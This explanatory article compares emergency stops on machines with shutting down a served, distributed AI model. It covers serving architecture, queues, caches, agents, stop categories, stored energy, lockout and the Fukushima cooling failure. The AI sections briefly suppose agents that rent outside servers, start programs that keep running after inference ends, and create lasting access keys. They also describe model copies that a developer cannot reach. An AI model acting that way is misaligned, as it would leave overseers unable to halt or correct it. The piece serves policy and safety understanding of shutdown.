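# Cutting Power to a Machine and Shutting Down a Distributed AI Model

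## What has to stop in a machine and in a served AI model

An emergency stop halts a machine's hazardous movements after a single human action, usually the push of a red button. In 2026, politicians and AI executives called for a comparable "kill switch" for AI models. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced a bill in the US Congress that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley as saying, "In a factory, it's one big switch". Nitzberg considers a kill switch for AI more an aspiration than a reality.

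Whether the comparison holds depends on what is running in each case and what keeps it running. This section covers what has to be stopped, not whether the model would cooperate.

### A worker stops a press

A mechanical power press shapes sheet metal between two dies. An electric motor turns a crankshaft through a clutch, and the crankshaft drives a heavy slide, which carries the upper die, down onto the lower one. Suppose a worker sees a colleague's hand under the slide and hits the red stop control. If the clutch can release partway through a stroke, OSHA's *Mechanical power presses*, the US workplace safety rules for these machines, requires even a brief touch of that control to release the clutch and apply the brake at once. The stop control must also override all others. The brake needs power to stay open, so it closes by itself if the power fails.

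An actuator is the part of a machine that turns energy into motion or force, such as an electric motor or a hydraulic cylinder. A hazardous movement is one that can injure a person within its reach, such as the slide's descent, but not the turning of a small fan behind a grille. A stop command is a signal to the machine's controls to end a movement, which the worker gives here by pressing the button.

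*Safety of machinery* (2015), ISO's international standard for emergency stops, requires a stop command to stay in force until a person resets it by hand. Until then, no start command may take effect on the stopped operations, and the reset itself must not start the machine. Engineers who follow the standard therefore have to ensure both that the movement ends and that it cannot begin again without a deliberate act.

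This works because the actuators need energy, which reaches them by a known route. In the simplest electrical arrangement, according to Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, pushing the button opens contactors, which are electrically operated switches between the supply and the drive, and the motion then runs down. Other arrangements brake under power before cutting it, and engineers sort the variants into numbered stop categories. The EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex) sets a general duty that the energy supply to the actuators concerned must be off after a normal stop. Where several machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt any linked equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.

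Anyone standing nearby can see whether the slide has stopped, and an engineer can time how long it takes to stop. OSHA's rules use that stopping time to set how far a light curtain or similar sensor that stops the press must be from the dies. The distance must be greater than the stopping time multiplied by 63 inches per second, OSHA's figure for the speed of a hand. If a press takes a quarter of a second to stop, the sensor must be more than 15.75 inches away. On some presses, a monitor also checks the brake at every stroke and blocks the next stroke if stopping has become too slow.

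### One request through a served model

A trained language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has the file can copy and reload them. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. Serving a model means keeping it loaded so that users can send it requests at any time.

Before the first request, the operator loads the model's weights from storage into the memory of accelerator chips, which are designed to multiply large tables of numbers. Each loaded, working copy is called a replica. A replica of a large model may take up several chips or machines, each holding some of the model's layers. A busy service runs many identical replicas, and any of them can answer a given request.

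Suppose a user asks for a summary of a contract. The request first reaches a gateway, the software at the entrance to the service, which checks the user's account and passes the request to a load balancer. The load balancer then assigns it to a replica. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform where the load balancer picks out the few replicas with the least work, then chooses the one most likely to have already processed the beginning of the same text. If that replica is busy, the request waits.

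Pan and Li (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems*, set out what the replica does next. Software has already cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model processes all the tokens of the prompt together and produces one new token. It then runs again on the prompt plus that token to get the next one:

x_{i+1} = LLM(x_1 … x_i)

Here x_1 to x_i are all the tokens so far and x_{i+1} is the next one. A summary of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 runs of the model, and the system can send the text to the user as the model generates it. In some systems, one group of machines processes the prompt and passes its intermediate results to another group, which generates the answer. A single request may therefore involve hardware in more than one place.

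Stopping the model is hard partly because many copies of it can run at once. Over the year to April 2026, Nixon and colleagues counted 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models on their platform, handled by 875,921 serving instances. Those instances did not all run at the same time. For one popular model, the number of active replicas rose and fell with the amount of text to process, and at busy times the load balancer spread a single user's requests over many of them. Switching off the replica that answered the last request therefore does little, because the next request goes to another replica.

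The replicas of one model may also run in different buildings, on different types of chip and under different owners. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it runs them on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). Customers can also reach Claude through Google's cloud business, so there are several gateways, run by more than one company. *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* (Larbi and Nardini, 2026) presents the Google service as suited to companies that need steady response times across continents. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) notes that serving a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a given model are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it.

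### Queues, caches and agents

Three common features of these services make a model harder to stop. If requests left no trace once answered, closing the gateways and waiting a minute or so would stop it.

A queue stores jobs until a worker process takes them. Some queues are short and sit directly in front of a replica, while others hold bulk work for hours, such as ten thousand documents to classify overnight. A waiting job uses no accelerator and produces no output, so an observer who watches only the chips would miss it. If the queue is stored separately from the replicas, as it usually is for bulk work, it remains after they shut down, and the job starts when a worker next becomes free. A job can also wait half-finished, as in the systems Pan and Li describe, which suspend a request when memory runs short and resume it later.

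A cache is a stored copy of earlier data or output, which saves fetching or computing it again. Replicas cache intermediate results from text they have recently processed, which are useless without the model. These results also stop being useful quickly. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, 99 percent of reuse came within 15 minutes of the previous request. Other caches hold finished answers. An application that stored yesterday's reply to a common question can show it to a new user today even if no replica is running, so the model seems to that user to be working.

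An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its output causes actions in other systems. The model writes an instruction, for example to search a database or send an email. An ordinary program carries out the instruction and adds the result to the prompt, and the model runs again to decide on the next step. One of the tools may start further agents, each with its own loop. Much of the demand on a service now seems to come from software. Nixon and colleagues found that about half of repeat requests from one user to the same model arrived within a tenth of a second of the one before, much faster than a person reads or types. They suggest that growing use of agents may partly explain why users return more quickly than earlier in the year.

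Stopping the replica that produced an agent's instructions does not stop or undo what the agent has done outside the service. If the agent has rented a server from another company and started a program there, that program keeps running after inference ends. Any access key the agent has created also keeps working for whoever holds it.

### Two questions about stopping

The comparison with the press depends on whether removing one supply halts everything and what observable condition counts as "stopped".

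Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation whom Hall interviewed, considers a local cutoff technically trivial, since a company that controls the servers can cut their power or unplug the network. He thinks doing this worldwide would be almost impossible. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* similarly says that powerful systems running across many computers have "no single plug to pull". These views are compatible, since one rack or one building may well have a single power supply. The disagreement is over how much of the model runs on that supply.

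The second question gets less attention. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, count what a kill switch would shut off among the points that lawmakers have left unclear. People who speak of stopping a model can mean at least five things:

1. No inference runs. No replica, anywhere, is producing output from these weights.
2. No user can reach it. Every gateway turns requests away, and no cache hands out the model's earlier answers.
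3. No job waits to run. The queues hold nothing for this model, including suspended requests and scheduled tasks, so no work resumes when computing capacity comes back.
4. No agent's effects continue. Nothing that an agent set going in other systems is still running or still able to act.
5. No usable copy of the weights remains. Nobody, inside the developer's company or outside it, can load the model again.

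In practice, meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee meeting the others. An operator that closes its gateways meets condition 2 if no cached answers are left, but replicas may keep working through jobs they accepted earlier. Switching off every replica meets condition 1 but leaves jobs in the queues. Destroying every copy of the weights, including those in chip memory, would end inference permanently, but a program that an agent had already started would keep running. Colgan and colleagues point out that a shutdown by the developer can fail because copies are already running on infrastructure it does not control, so a developer acting alone may not be able to meet even condition 1.

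On the press, most of this comes down to seeing that the slide is still and having a stop command that prevents a restart until someone resets it. These correspond roughly to conditions 1 and 3. Condition 5 has no counterpart on an ordinary press, because the slide cannot copy itself elsewhere.

Each condition also needs a stated scope. For machinery, ISO calls this the span of control, the predetermined section of the machinery that a given emergency stop device controls. Software stops also have a scope. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) that the agent needs to act on a system. Using it on one agent stops that agent, but the underlying model continues to answer everyone else.

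## How removing energy from actuators stops a machine

The press stops because a clutch releases the slide and a brake holds it. Many newer machines have no clutch, and an electronic drive powers the motor and sets its speed. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen et al., 2019) describes drives with closed-loop speed control, which measure and correct the motor's speed, as the state of the art. Stopping such a machine requires removing energy from the motor itself. Engineers can choose where along the supply to do this, and whether to do it before or after the machine has slowed down.

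### From the button to standstill

Suppose an electric motor turns a steel cutting disc 60 cm across. The disc has a brake that a spring presses shut and an electromagnet holds open. A worker sees a colleague reach towards the disc and hits the emergency stop button. In the simplest arrangement, five things follow:

1. The button opens an electrical contact and latches in that position.
2. The safety relay, a switching device wired to this contact, loses its input current and drops out, which means that its own contacts spring open.
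3. The open relay contacts remove the motor's energy, either by opening contactors in the supply or by blocking the drive.
4. The brake's electromagnet also loses its current, and the spring presses the brake shut.
5. Friction turns the disc's remaining motion into heat until the disc stands still.

The first four steps usually take a small fraction of a second. Nearly all of the stopping time goes on the fifth.

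The machine runs only while current flows through the button's contact and the relay. Stopping it requires no signal, and a broken wire has the same effect as a push on the button. The 2006 edition of ISO's emergency stop standard also required the push itself to force the contact open, so that the stop does not depend on a spring inside the button.

For the third step, the traditional method is to put two contactors in series between the supply and the drive. If heat has welded one shut, the other still breaks the circuit.

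The newer method is safe torque off, a drive function that cuts off the current the motor needs to produce torque, or turning force. The drive normally switches its transistors on and off thousands of times a second, in a pattern that makes the motor's magnetic field rotate and turn the rotor. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals. The drive still has supply voltage, but the field no longer rotates and the motor cannot turn the disc. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety subfunctions*, a drive maker's guide, requires a safety relay or safety controller outside the drive to trigger the function, so the software that normally sets the speed is not involved.

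### The controller can stay on

The international standard *Electrical equipment of machines* (IEC 60204-1, 2016) includes a diagram of a typical machine that shows the programmable controller, the motor control equipment and the motors as separate blocks. A stop can cut power between the motor control equipment and the motors while the controller keeps running.

Suppose a software fault makes the controller keep sending the command "turn at 1,500 rpm" after the worker has hit the button. The drive receives the command, but safe torque off has blocked its transistors, so the command has no effect. The disc stops without anyone having to find the fault or get the software to respond.

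Engineers have good reasons to leave the controller on. It keeps track of where the moving parts are and can record what went wrong. Other equipment may need power for safety. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which could release a workpiece at speed if the power failed. The emergency stop also must not impair functions that free trapped people or suppress fires. It removes the energy that drives the hazardous movements, which may be only part of what the machine consumes.

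A drive in safe torque off can still give people working near the machine an electric shock, because its power is left on. The IEC standard distinguishes emergency stop from emergency switching off, which disconnects the electricity. Data centres have a comparable emergency power-off.

The second is that the controller's last command may still be pending when someone releases the button, so a reset must only permit a restart, not cause one. Even so, ISO warns that an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. Before reaching into the machine, a fitter should disconnect the supply and lock the switch open.

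### Three ways to stop

The IEC standard sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the actuators' power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* restates the definitions from the European version:

| Stop category | Power while the machine slows | Power at standstill | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Off | Yes |
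| 1 | On, to brake the machine | Off | Yes |
| 2 | On, to brake the machine | On | No |

The standard calls a category 0 stop "uncontrolled", meaning only that the drive does not control how the machine slows down. A mechanical brake may still act, as it does on the cutting disc. In its 2006 edition, ISO also counted mechanical disconnection between the actuator and the moving part as category 0. By that definition, the press makes a category 0 stop when its clutch releases, even if its motor keeps turning.

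Category 1 is useful where the way a machine slows down affects safety. Each joint of an industrial robot has its own motor. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, every joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path and loses power once it stands still. Universal Robots uses category 0 when the robot has exceeded a safety limit or a safety-related part of the controls has failed, because it makes little sense to rely on the controls for a controlled stop in those cases.

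Category 2 suits pauses in normal work. A robot waiting two seconds for the next part can hold its position under power and then continue without delay.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, a motor maker's restatement of the rule, leaves the choice between them to a risk assessment of the machine. wenglor's *Stop Category* also rules out category 2 for a shutdown in the event of danger. Category 2 is excluded because the motor still has power after the stop and the drive actively holds it in place. If the drive misreads its position sensor or receives a wrong command, the machine can move again. ISO's definition of an emergency includes hazards from a malfunction of any part of the machine, and that part may be the drive or its controller.

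The same objection applies to category 1 while the machine is braking, since the drive still has power, but only for a limited time. In the usual design, pressing the button starts a timer in the safety relay, which triggers safe torque off when the time runs out, whatever the drive has done in the meantime. This function is called safe stop 1. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association that published Werner and colleagues' report, lists it with safe torque off among the standard safety functions of drives. Category 0 also has priority over category 1, according to Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function*, so a category 0 stop can cut the power while a category 1 stop is still in progress.

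### The rule in EU law

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets out the legal duties in section 1.2.4 of its Annex III. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive.

For a normal stop, the machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete standstill. Once the hazardous movement has ended, the machine must cut off the energy to "the actuators concerned". This requirement covers only the actuators that drive the stopped functions, so the controller, the lights and a cooling fan may stay on. The energy only has to be off after the movement ends, so the machine may use power to brake, as in a category 1 stop.

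The Regulation makes an exception for machines that, for operational reasons, need a stop that leaves their actuators supplied with energy, but requires that "the stop condition shall be monitored and maintained". This is close to a category 2 stop with a safeguard added. A typical monitor compares the position sensor's reading with the position at which the machine stopped, and cuts the power if the two diverge.

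A separate clause requires the emergency stop to halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and to be available in every operating mode. Cutting the power immediately (category 0) is not always the quickest way to stop a machine. A machine does not need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time.

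Other clauses require that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. A fault in the control system's hardware or logic, or an interruption of the power supply or network connection, must not create a hazardous situation or cause a moving part or anything the machine is holding to fall or fly out. This last requirement matters for raised loads, which can fall when the power is lost.

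### How long a rotor takes to stop

The cutting disc shows how much depends on the choice of category. Suppose it weighs about 44 kg and turns at 1,500 rpm. Its moment of inertia I, which measures how strongly it resists a change in its rotation, is about 2 kg·m². Its angular speed ω is

ω = 2π × 1,500 / 60 ≈ 157 radians per second

and its energy of motion is

E = ½ I ω² = ½ × 2 × 157.1² ≈ 24,700 joules, or 24.7 kJ.

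The same energy would lift a 100 kg weight about 25 metres. Cutting the power adds nothing to this store of energy but removes none of it either. The disc stops only when friction or a brake has taken all of it. If the total braking torque T is constant, the time to standstill is

t = I ω / T.

Bearing friction and air resistance might slow the disc with a torque of 5 N·m. The disc then coasts for 2 × 157.1 / 5 ≈ 63 seconds and makes about 785 turns. A brake that adds 100 N·m raises the total to 105 N·m and stops the disc in about 3 seconds, after about 37 turns.

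The brake's 100 N·m can come from two places. A spring-applied brake needs no power to close, so the safety relay can cut all power at once and the disc still stops in 3 seconds. Alternatively, the drive can reverse the direction of the motor's torque and use the motor itself as a brake. The drive has to stay powered for that, which makes the stop category 1. If the machine has no mechanical brake, a category 0 stop is the slowest one available:

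| Arrangement | When the motor loses power | Time to standstill | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0, no brake | At once | 63 s | 785 |
| Category 0, spring-applied brake | At once | 3 s | 37 |
| Category 1, motor brakes | After standstill | 3 s | 37 |
| Category 1, motor fails to brake and runs at full speed until a 4 s timer cuts power | After 4 s | 67 s | 885 |

The last row is the main argument against relying on the motor alone. The timer guarantees that the motor will lose its power, but not that the disc will have slowed down by then. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes the controlled braking in category 1 as a function that is not itself safety-relevant. If 63 seconds of coasting would be dangerous, the machine also needs a mechanical brake or a locked guard that keeps people away.

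Shortening the delay to remove energy sooner can make the stop much longer. With a timer set to 2 seconds, the disc would still be turning at about 500 rpm when the motor lost its power, and without a mechanical brake it would coast for another 21 seconds. Lenze's *i700 BS*, a drive maker's example of a category 1 emergency stop, requires the delay to be longer than the time the motor takes to halt. It also switches off the brake's power 100 milliseconds before the delay ends, so that the brake has begun to close before the motor loses its torque. On restart the brake stays shut for another 100 milliseconds, which keeps a suspended load from sagging.

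Speed affects stopping time more than the choice of switch does. At 3,000 rpm the disc would hold four times the energy, nearly 99 kJ, and would take twice as long to stop with the same brake. Raising a machine's speed therefore lengthens its emergency stop, even if the button and wiring stay the same.

European law treats coasting as a separate hazard. If someone could touch a woodworking machine's tool while it runs down, the machine must have an automatic brake that stops the tool in a "sufficiently short time". If an operator could reach the danger zone behind a movable guard before the risk has ended, the Regulation requires a lock that keeps the guard closed until then. On the unbraked disc, that lock would have to hold for more than a minute after the motor lost power.

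### Stopping time sets the safe distance

International standards have a more general counterpart to OSHA's distance rule for presses. It applies, for example, to a light curtain, which is a row of light beams in front of a danger zone. When a hand interrupts a beam, the machine stops automatically. Engineers therefore need to know the stopping time when they design the machine.

ISO published a new edition of its standard for placing such safeguards, ISO 13855, in November 2024. The principle, as Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains it, is that any dangerous movement must have ended before any part of the body can reach the danger point. In its basic form, the calculation is

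minimum distance = approach speed × total stopping time + additions.

The total stopping time runs from the moment a hand breaks the light curtain's beam until the machine is at a standstill. It includes the response times of the curtain and the safety relay as well as the machine's run-down. The additions to the safety distance allow for how far a finger or hand can pass through the curtain before a beam detects it.

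Take a machine with a total stopping time of 0.20 seconds and a hand that approaches at 2,000 millimetres per second, a common design figure for light curtains. The hand covers

2,000 mm/s × 0.20 s = 400 mm

before the machine stops, so the curtain has to be at least 400 mm away before any additions. OSHA's slower hand speed of 63 inches (1,600 mm) per second would give 320 mm for the same machine. The required distance therefore depends on an assumption about people as well as on a measurement of the machine.

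Suppose the brake wears and the total rises to 0.25 seconds. The hand can now travel 500 mm before the machine stops, so a curtain mounted at 400 mm is 100 mm too close, even though every switch and relay still works. A test would have to time the stop to find this fault, because the machine does still stop.

By the same calculation, a light curtain would not suit the cutting disc. Even at the slower hand speed, the curtain would have to be 4.8 metres away if the disc brakes to a stop in 3 seconds, and about 100 metres away if it coasts for 63 seconds. A locked guard is the practical choice.

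An emergency stop button cannot offer the same guarantee as a light curtain because somebody first has to notice the danger and reach the button. The machine stops within a limited time after the push, but no designer can put a firm limit on how long the person takes to push the button. The European Regulation therefore requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards, not replace them.

### One button on a line of machines

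Factories often link several machines, and one button may then have to cut off several energy supplies at once.

Suppose a robot loads metal sheets into a press and a conveyor carries the finished parts away. Each machine has its own electrical feed and drives, and the press also uses compressed air for its clutch. When a worker at the press hits the emergency stop, the button interrupts one safety circuit. Relays in that circuit then cut the energy supply separately at the robot's drives, the press's clutch valve and perhaps the conveyor's contactors.

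The designers have to decide in advance which machines each button stops, known as its span of control. The robot should clearly stop along with the press, because its arm reaches between the dies. The conveyor can keep running if it only carries finished parts away from people, but it should stop too if a jam at its far end could throw parts off. On a line where the conveyor carries parts through an oven, stopping it could leave them to overheat and catch fire.

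The European rule on linked equipment sets a minimum for such decisions. It covers dangerous equipment, whether or not that equipment shares a cable or an owner with the machine that has the stop button.

A worker can misjudge an emergency stop's span of control even when the designers understand it. ISO requires that anyone be able to press an emergency stop without first thinking through the consequences. A worker who hits the nearest button while a robot holds a colleague against a fence will assume that it stops the robot. If the button stops only the conveyor, the colleague remains in danger even though the button worked as designed.

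Portable controls create a related risk, because someone may reach for a disconnected unit. The 2006 edition of ISO's standard advised designers to prevent confusion between active and inactive controls. For machines with several control positions, the European Regulation requires that using one position disable the others, except for their stop and emergency stop controls. Every connected stop button therefore keeps working, even at positions from which nobody can currently start the machine.

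Restarting a line takes similar care. ISO's 2006 edition allowed a reset only at the place where someone had triggered the stop, so a supervisor in a control room could not clear the command while a worker was still beside the press.

### What makes the stop well defined

Four properties of the cutting disc and its supply allow engineers to say exactly what the stop will do:

- **The hazard needs energy.** The motor cannot keep the disc turning without a supply, and friction or the brake then uses up the energy already in the disc. A load held up by a hydraulic cylinder lacks this property, because the load can fall when pressure is lost.
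- **The energy's path is known.** The wiring diagram shows every route by which electricity reaches the motor, so the designers can put a switch in each one. A line of machines has more routes, but the designers can still list them. The guarantee fails if someone later adds a second supply that the safety circuit does not interrupt.
- **Standstill can be measured.** A speed sensor can detect whether the disc is turning, and a guard lock can stay closed until it has stopped. The measurement does not depend on the controller's record of the commands it has sent. An engineer can therefore tell a machine that has stopped from one that has merely received a stop command.
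- **The time has a limit.** The highest permitted speed, the inertia and the weakest acceptable braking torque give the longest stopping time. If the disc's brake could weaken from 100 N·m to 70 N·m before its next inspection, the designers would have to allow 4.2 seconds instead of 3. The limit holds only while the brake stays above that figure, which is why engineers have to time the stop again during the machine's working life.

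## Energy that remains after a machine's power is cut

The cutting disc's only dangerous energy is its rotation, which friction stops in about a minute even without a brake. Other machines can injure someone hours after they have stopped and every supply has been disconnected, because they still hold stored energy. This energy can remain in raised or moving parts, springs, pressure or electric charge.

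A machine has stopped when its hazardous movements have ended, but it is in a safe state only when it no longer poses a risk of harm. Some machines need power to stay in that state.

### Raised loads

Suppose a gripper holds an engine block 2 metres above the floor on a vertical axis, a motor-driven slide that moves up and down. Together they weigh 200 kg. At standstill, according to DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), usually only the brake inside the drive motor holds such an axis up. If the brake lets go, the load falls to the floor in 0.64 seconds and lands at 6.3 metres per second. Its stored energy is

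E = m g h = 200 × 9.81 × 2 ≈ 3,900 joules,

about a sixth of what the spinning disc holds.

The usual remedy is a fail-safe brake, spring-applied like the one on the cutting disc. Industrial Technology's *Intelligent monitoring of brakes for vertical axes* explains that when the supply fails, a good drive can still slow a moving load to a stop but cannot then hold it up.

Wear or oil can weaken the brake without anyone noticing. DGUV therefore recommends an automatic test that applies a set torque to the closed brake at least once every eight hours or every shift. Where people have to work underneath the axis, DGUV also calls for a redundant device to keep it from falling, such as a second brake. The test shows only that the brake can hold a stationary load. A brake grips differently when its surfaces are sliding, so one that passes may still take longer than before to stop a moving load.

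For repairs, the fitter should lower the axis to its lowest position, or prop it up or lock it in place with a mechanical block, rather than rely on the brake.

### Pressure and springs

A pneumatic cylinder with a bore of 100 mm, supplied at 6 bar, pushes with about 4,700 newtons, roughly the weight of a 480 kg load. That force remains after the compressor is switched off if a closed valve traps air in the cylinder. If a jammed part is holding the piston back, the piston can shoot forward when a fitter frees the part.

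Workers vent the compressed air that remains and check that the gauge has dropped to zero. Hydraulic oil hardly compresses, so releasing a small amount is often enough to relieve its pressure. But many hydraulic systems also have an accumulator, a vessel in which the oil compresses a gas. The gas can keep driving a cylinder after the pump stops, so the accumulator needs venting too.

Venting can itself cause an accident. If the pressure is holding up a load, venting drops the load, so the fitter has to prop it up first.

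A compressed spring can keep its energy for years. One with a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, compressed by 10 cm, holds 250 joules, about as much as a 10 kg hammer dropped from 2.5 metres. The fitter either lets it extend under control or pins it in place. The springs in a fail-safe brake need particular care, because taking the brake apart also removes what was holding up the load.

### A charged capacitor

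An electronic drive converts alternating current from the mains into direct current and smooths it with capacitors, which store electric charge. Engineers call this stage the DC bus. On a 400-volt three-phase supply, the bus charges to roughly the peak mains voltage, 400 × √2 ≈ 565 volts.

After someone disconnects the supply, the capacitors discharge through a resistor connected across them. The voltage after t seconds is

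V = V₀e^(−t/RC)

where V₀ is the starting voltage, R the resistance in ohms and C the capacitance in farads. The time to fall to 60 volts is therefore

t = RC × ln(565 / 60) ≈ 2.24 RC.

The IEC standard for machines' electrical equipment requires the residual voltage on exposed live parts to fall to 60 volts or less within 5 seconds of disconnection, or within 1 second if pulling out a plug leaves its pins exposed. Parts holding no more than 60 microcoulombs of charge are exempt.

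Take a drive with a capacitance of 1,000 microfarads. At 565 volts it holds 160 joules, and its charge is more than 9,000 times the exempt amount. The choice of resistor determines how long it stays dangerous:

| Resistor | RC | Time to fall to 60 V | Heat from the resistor while the machine runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 Ω | 47 s | 105 s | 7 W |
| 2,230 Ω | 2.23 s | 5 s | 143 W |
| 446 Ω | 0.446 s | 1 s | 716 W |

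With the largest resistor, the bus is still at about 508 volts after 5 seconds. The smaller ones meet the limits but waste power for as long as the machine is on. The standard allows a slower discharge where a fast one would interfere with the equipment's proper functioning. The manufacturer must then post a durable warning notice near the enclosure, giving the time to wait before opening it. According to a note in the standard, drives and DC buses typically need more than 5 seconds.

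The waiting time given on a notice is correct only if the resistor works. If it has burnt out, the voltage may hardly fall. The calculation may also have left out some capacitors. Electronics Online's *IEC 60204-1*, a trade article on the filters that suppress electrical interference, notes that there are often other capacitors beside the filter and advises measuring the discharge time of the whole system.

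### Magnets and clamps that need power to hold

An electromagnet that lifts steel plates has the opposite problem, because cutting its power creates the hazard. The same is true of ISO's example, a magnetic chuck, and of a clamp held shut by air pressure.

Designers can reverse the arrangement so that the device needs power to release its load but not to hold it. A spring can keep the clamp closed until air pressure opens it. A permanent magnet can hold the plate until a coil briefly cancels the magnet's field. Where neither is practical, a backup battery can keep an electromagnet on for a limited time, during which the operator must lower the plate to the ground.

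The IEC standard requires an emergency stop to end with the actuators' power off, except where removing power would create additional risks. In those cases, the machine may brake to a stop and keep its power on. A monitor must then check that the machine stays still and, if it moves, remove the power without creating a hazard.

### Lockout and verification

Repair work brings people closest to stored energy, since a fitter may have to put an arm where the machine normally cuts or presses. OSHA issued a rule for this work in 1989, *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)*, and expected it to prevent about 122 deaths a year. The current text, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, requires these steps in order:

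1. **Prepare.** The fitter finds out what kinds of energy the machine uses, how much of each there is and how to control them.
2. **Shut down.** Someone turns the machine off in the normal way.
3. **Isolate.** The fitter operates every device that physically blocks energy from the machine, such as a disconnect switch or a line valve.
4. **Lock.** The fitter locks each of these devices in the off position. The lock identifies the person who put it there.
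5. **Deal with stored energy.** The fitter releases it, disconnects it or restrains it.
6. **Verify.** Before starting work, the fitter checks that the isolation has worked.

The rule counts a machine as "energized" if it contains stored energy, even when no power supply is connected. It also does not count push buttons, including emergency stop buttons, as devices that can isolate a machine.

Verification is a separate step because a fitter can carry out the others carefully and still be wrong. For example, a fitter working on one of two identical presses might lock the switch that feeds the other. The press being worked on would be still, but it could start at any moment. OSHA's *Typical Minimal Lockout Procedure*, a model for employers, has the fitter make sure that nobody is exposed and then try the start button. If the press moves, the fitter has found the mistake in time. After the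 test, the fitter returns the control to off.

Trying the start button is not enough to confirm that a machine is safe to work on. The machine would also fail to start if its start circuit were broken, and a machine that cannot start may still contain a charged capacitor or a pressurised cylinder. Detecting these requires a voltmeter and a pressure gauge. Some energy can also build up again, for example when a leaking valve slowly refills a cylinder. OSHA then requires the checks to continue until the work is finished or the energy can no longer build up.

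OSHA normally requires employers to write down a procedure for each machine. It makes an exception only if the machine meets a list of conditions, including that it has no hazardous stored energy, it has a single energy source, and one lock on that source deactivates it completely. Such a machine comes closest to the popular idea of an off switch.

### Emergency stop and emergency switching off

Stopping a machine's movement does not help if the hazard is the electricity itself. For example, an overhead crane may draw its current from bare conductor bars along the wall, with only their height to keep people away. If a worker on a ladder touches a bar, an emergency stop can halt the crane but leave the bar live.

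The IEC standard defines emergency switching off as a separate operation from an emergency stop. It disconnects the electrical supply to all or part of an installation where there is a risk of electric shock or another electrical hazard. Pilz's *Emergency stop halts a hazardous movement* notes that an emergency stop need not disconnect the supply.

Using the wrong operation can make matters worse. Emergency switching off also cuts power to every motor on that supply, so a disc that relies on its motor for braking would coast for a minute. If a machine cannot tolerate that, the standard suggests protecting people from the live parts in another way, so that emergency switching off is unnecessary. Neither operation discharges a capacitor.

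The standard also describes emergency start, which starts a process or movement to remove or avoid a hazard, and emergency switching on, which supplies electricity to equipment meant for emergencies. Turning off a machine that needs either operation is not enough to make it safe.

### A reactor after shutdown

A nuclear reactor is the extreme case. It produces heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction, which operators can stop within seconds by inserting control rods. But the fragments of the split atoms remain radioactive and, as the nuclear engineer Touran (2011) explains, keep producing heat after the chain reaction ends. Operators cannot switch off this heat, which is called decay heat.

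According to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, a reactor typically produces about 7 percent of its previous power immediately after shutdown. The figure may fall to about 2 percent within the first hour and 1 percent within the first day, and then declines much more slowly.

These small percentages still amount to a lot of heat because a reactor's total output is so large. Unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan produced 784 megawatts of electricity. Reactors of its type turn about a third of their heat into electricity, so it produced roughly 2,400 megawatts of heat. One percent of that is 24 megawatts, enough to boil away about 38 tonnes of water an hour.

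When an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the control rods went into all three operating reactors automatically. According to the *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's operator, the site lost its outside power supply, but emergency diesel generators started and cooling continued. A tsunami then flooded the generators and the seawater pumps. Batteries also flooded or ran down, so the operators lost much of their ability to monitor and cool the reactors from the control room.

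The American Nuclear Society notes that most of the remaining cooling systems needed mains-type alternating current. Unit 3 did better at first because its battery circuits had not flooded. The Government of Japan recorded that one of the unit's cooling systems, whose valves ran on battery power, restarted at 16:03 and worked until 11:36 the next morning. But the seawater pumps were not working, so the plant could not transfer the heat to the sea.

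The water in the reactors boiled away, and the exposed fuel overheated. Its metal casing reacted with steam and produced hydrogen. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found in its report on the accident that all three cores had melted and that the containment vessels around them had failed. The authorities evacuated everyone within 20 km of the plant. TEPCO's *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* attributes the accident to a failure to cool the reactors, not a failure to stop them.

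The Unit 4 reactor was already shut down for an inspection when the earthquake struck, but hydrogen exploded in its building too. TEPCO believes the gas came from Unit 3, through pipes that connected both units to a shared exhaust stack.

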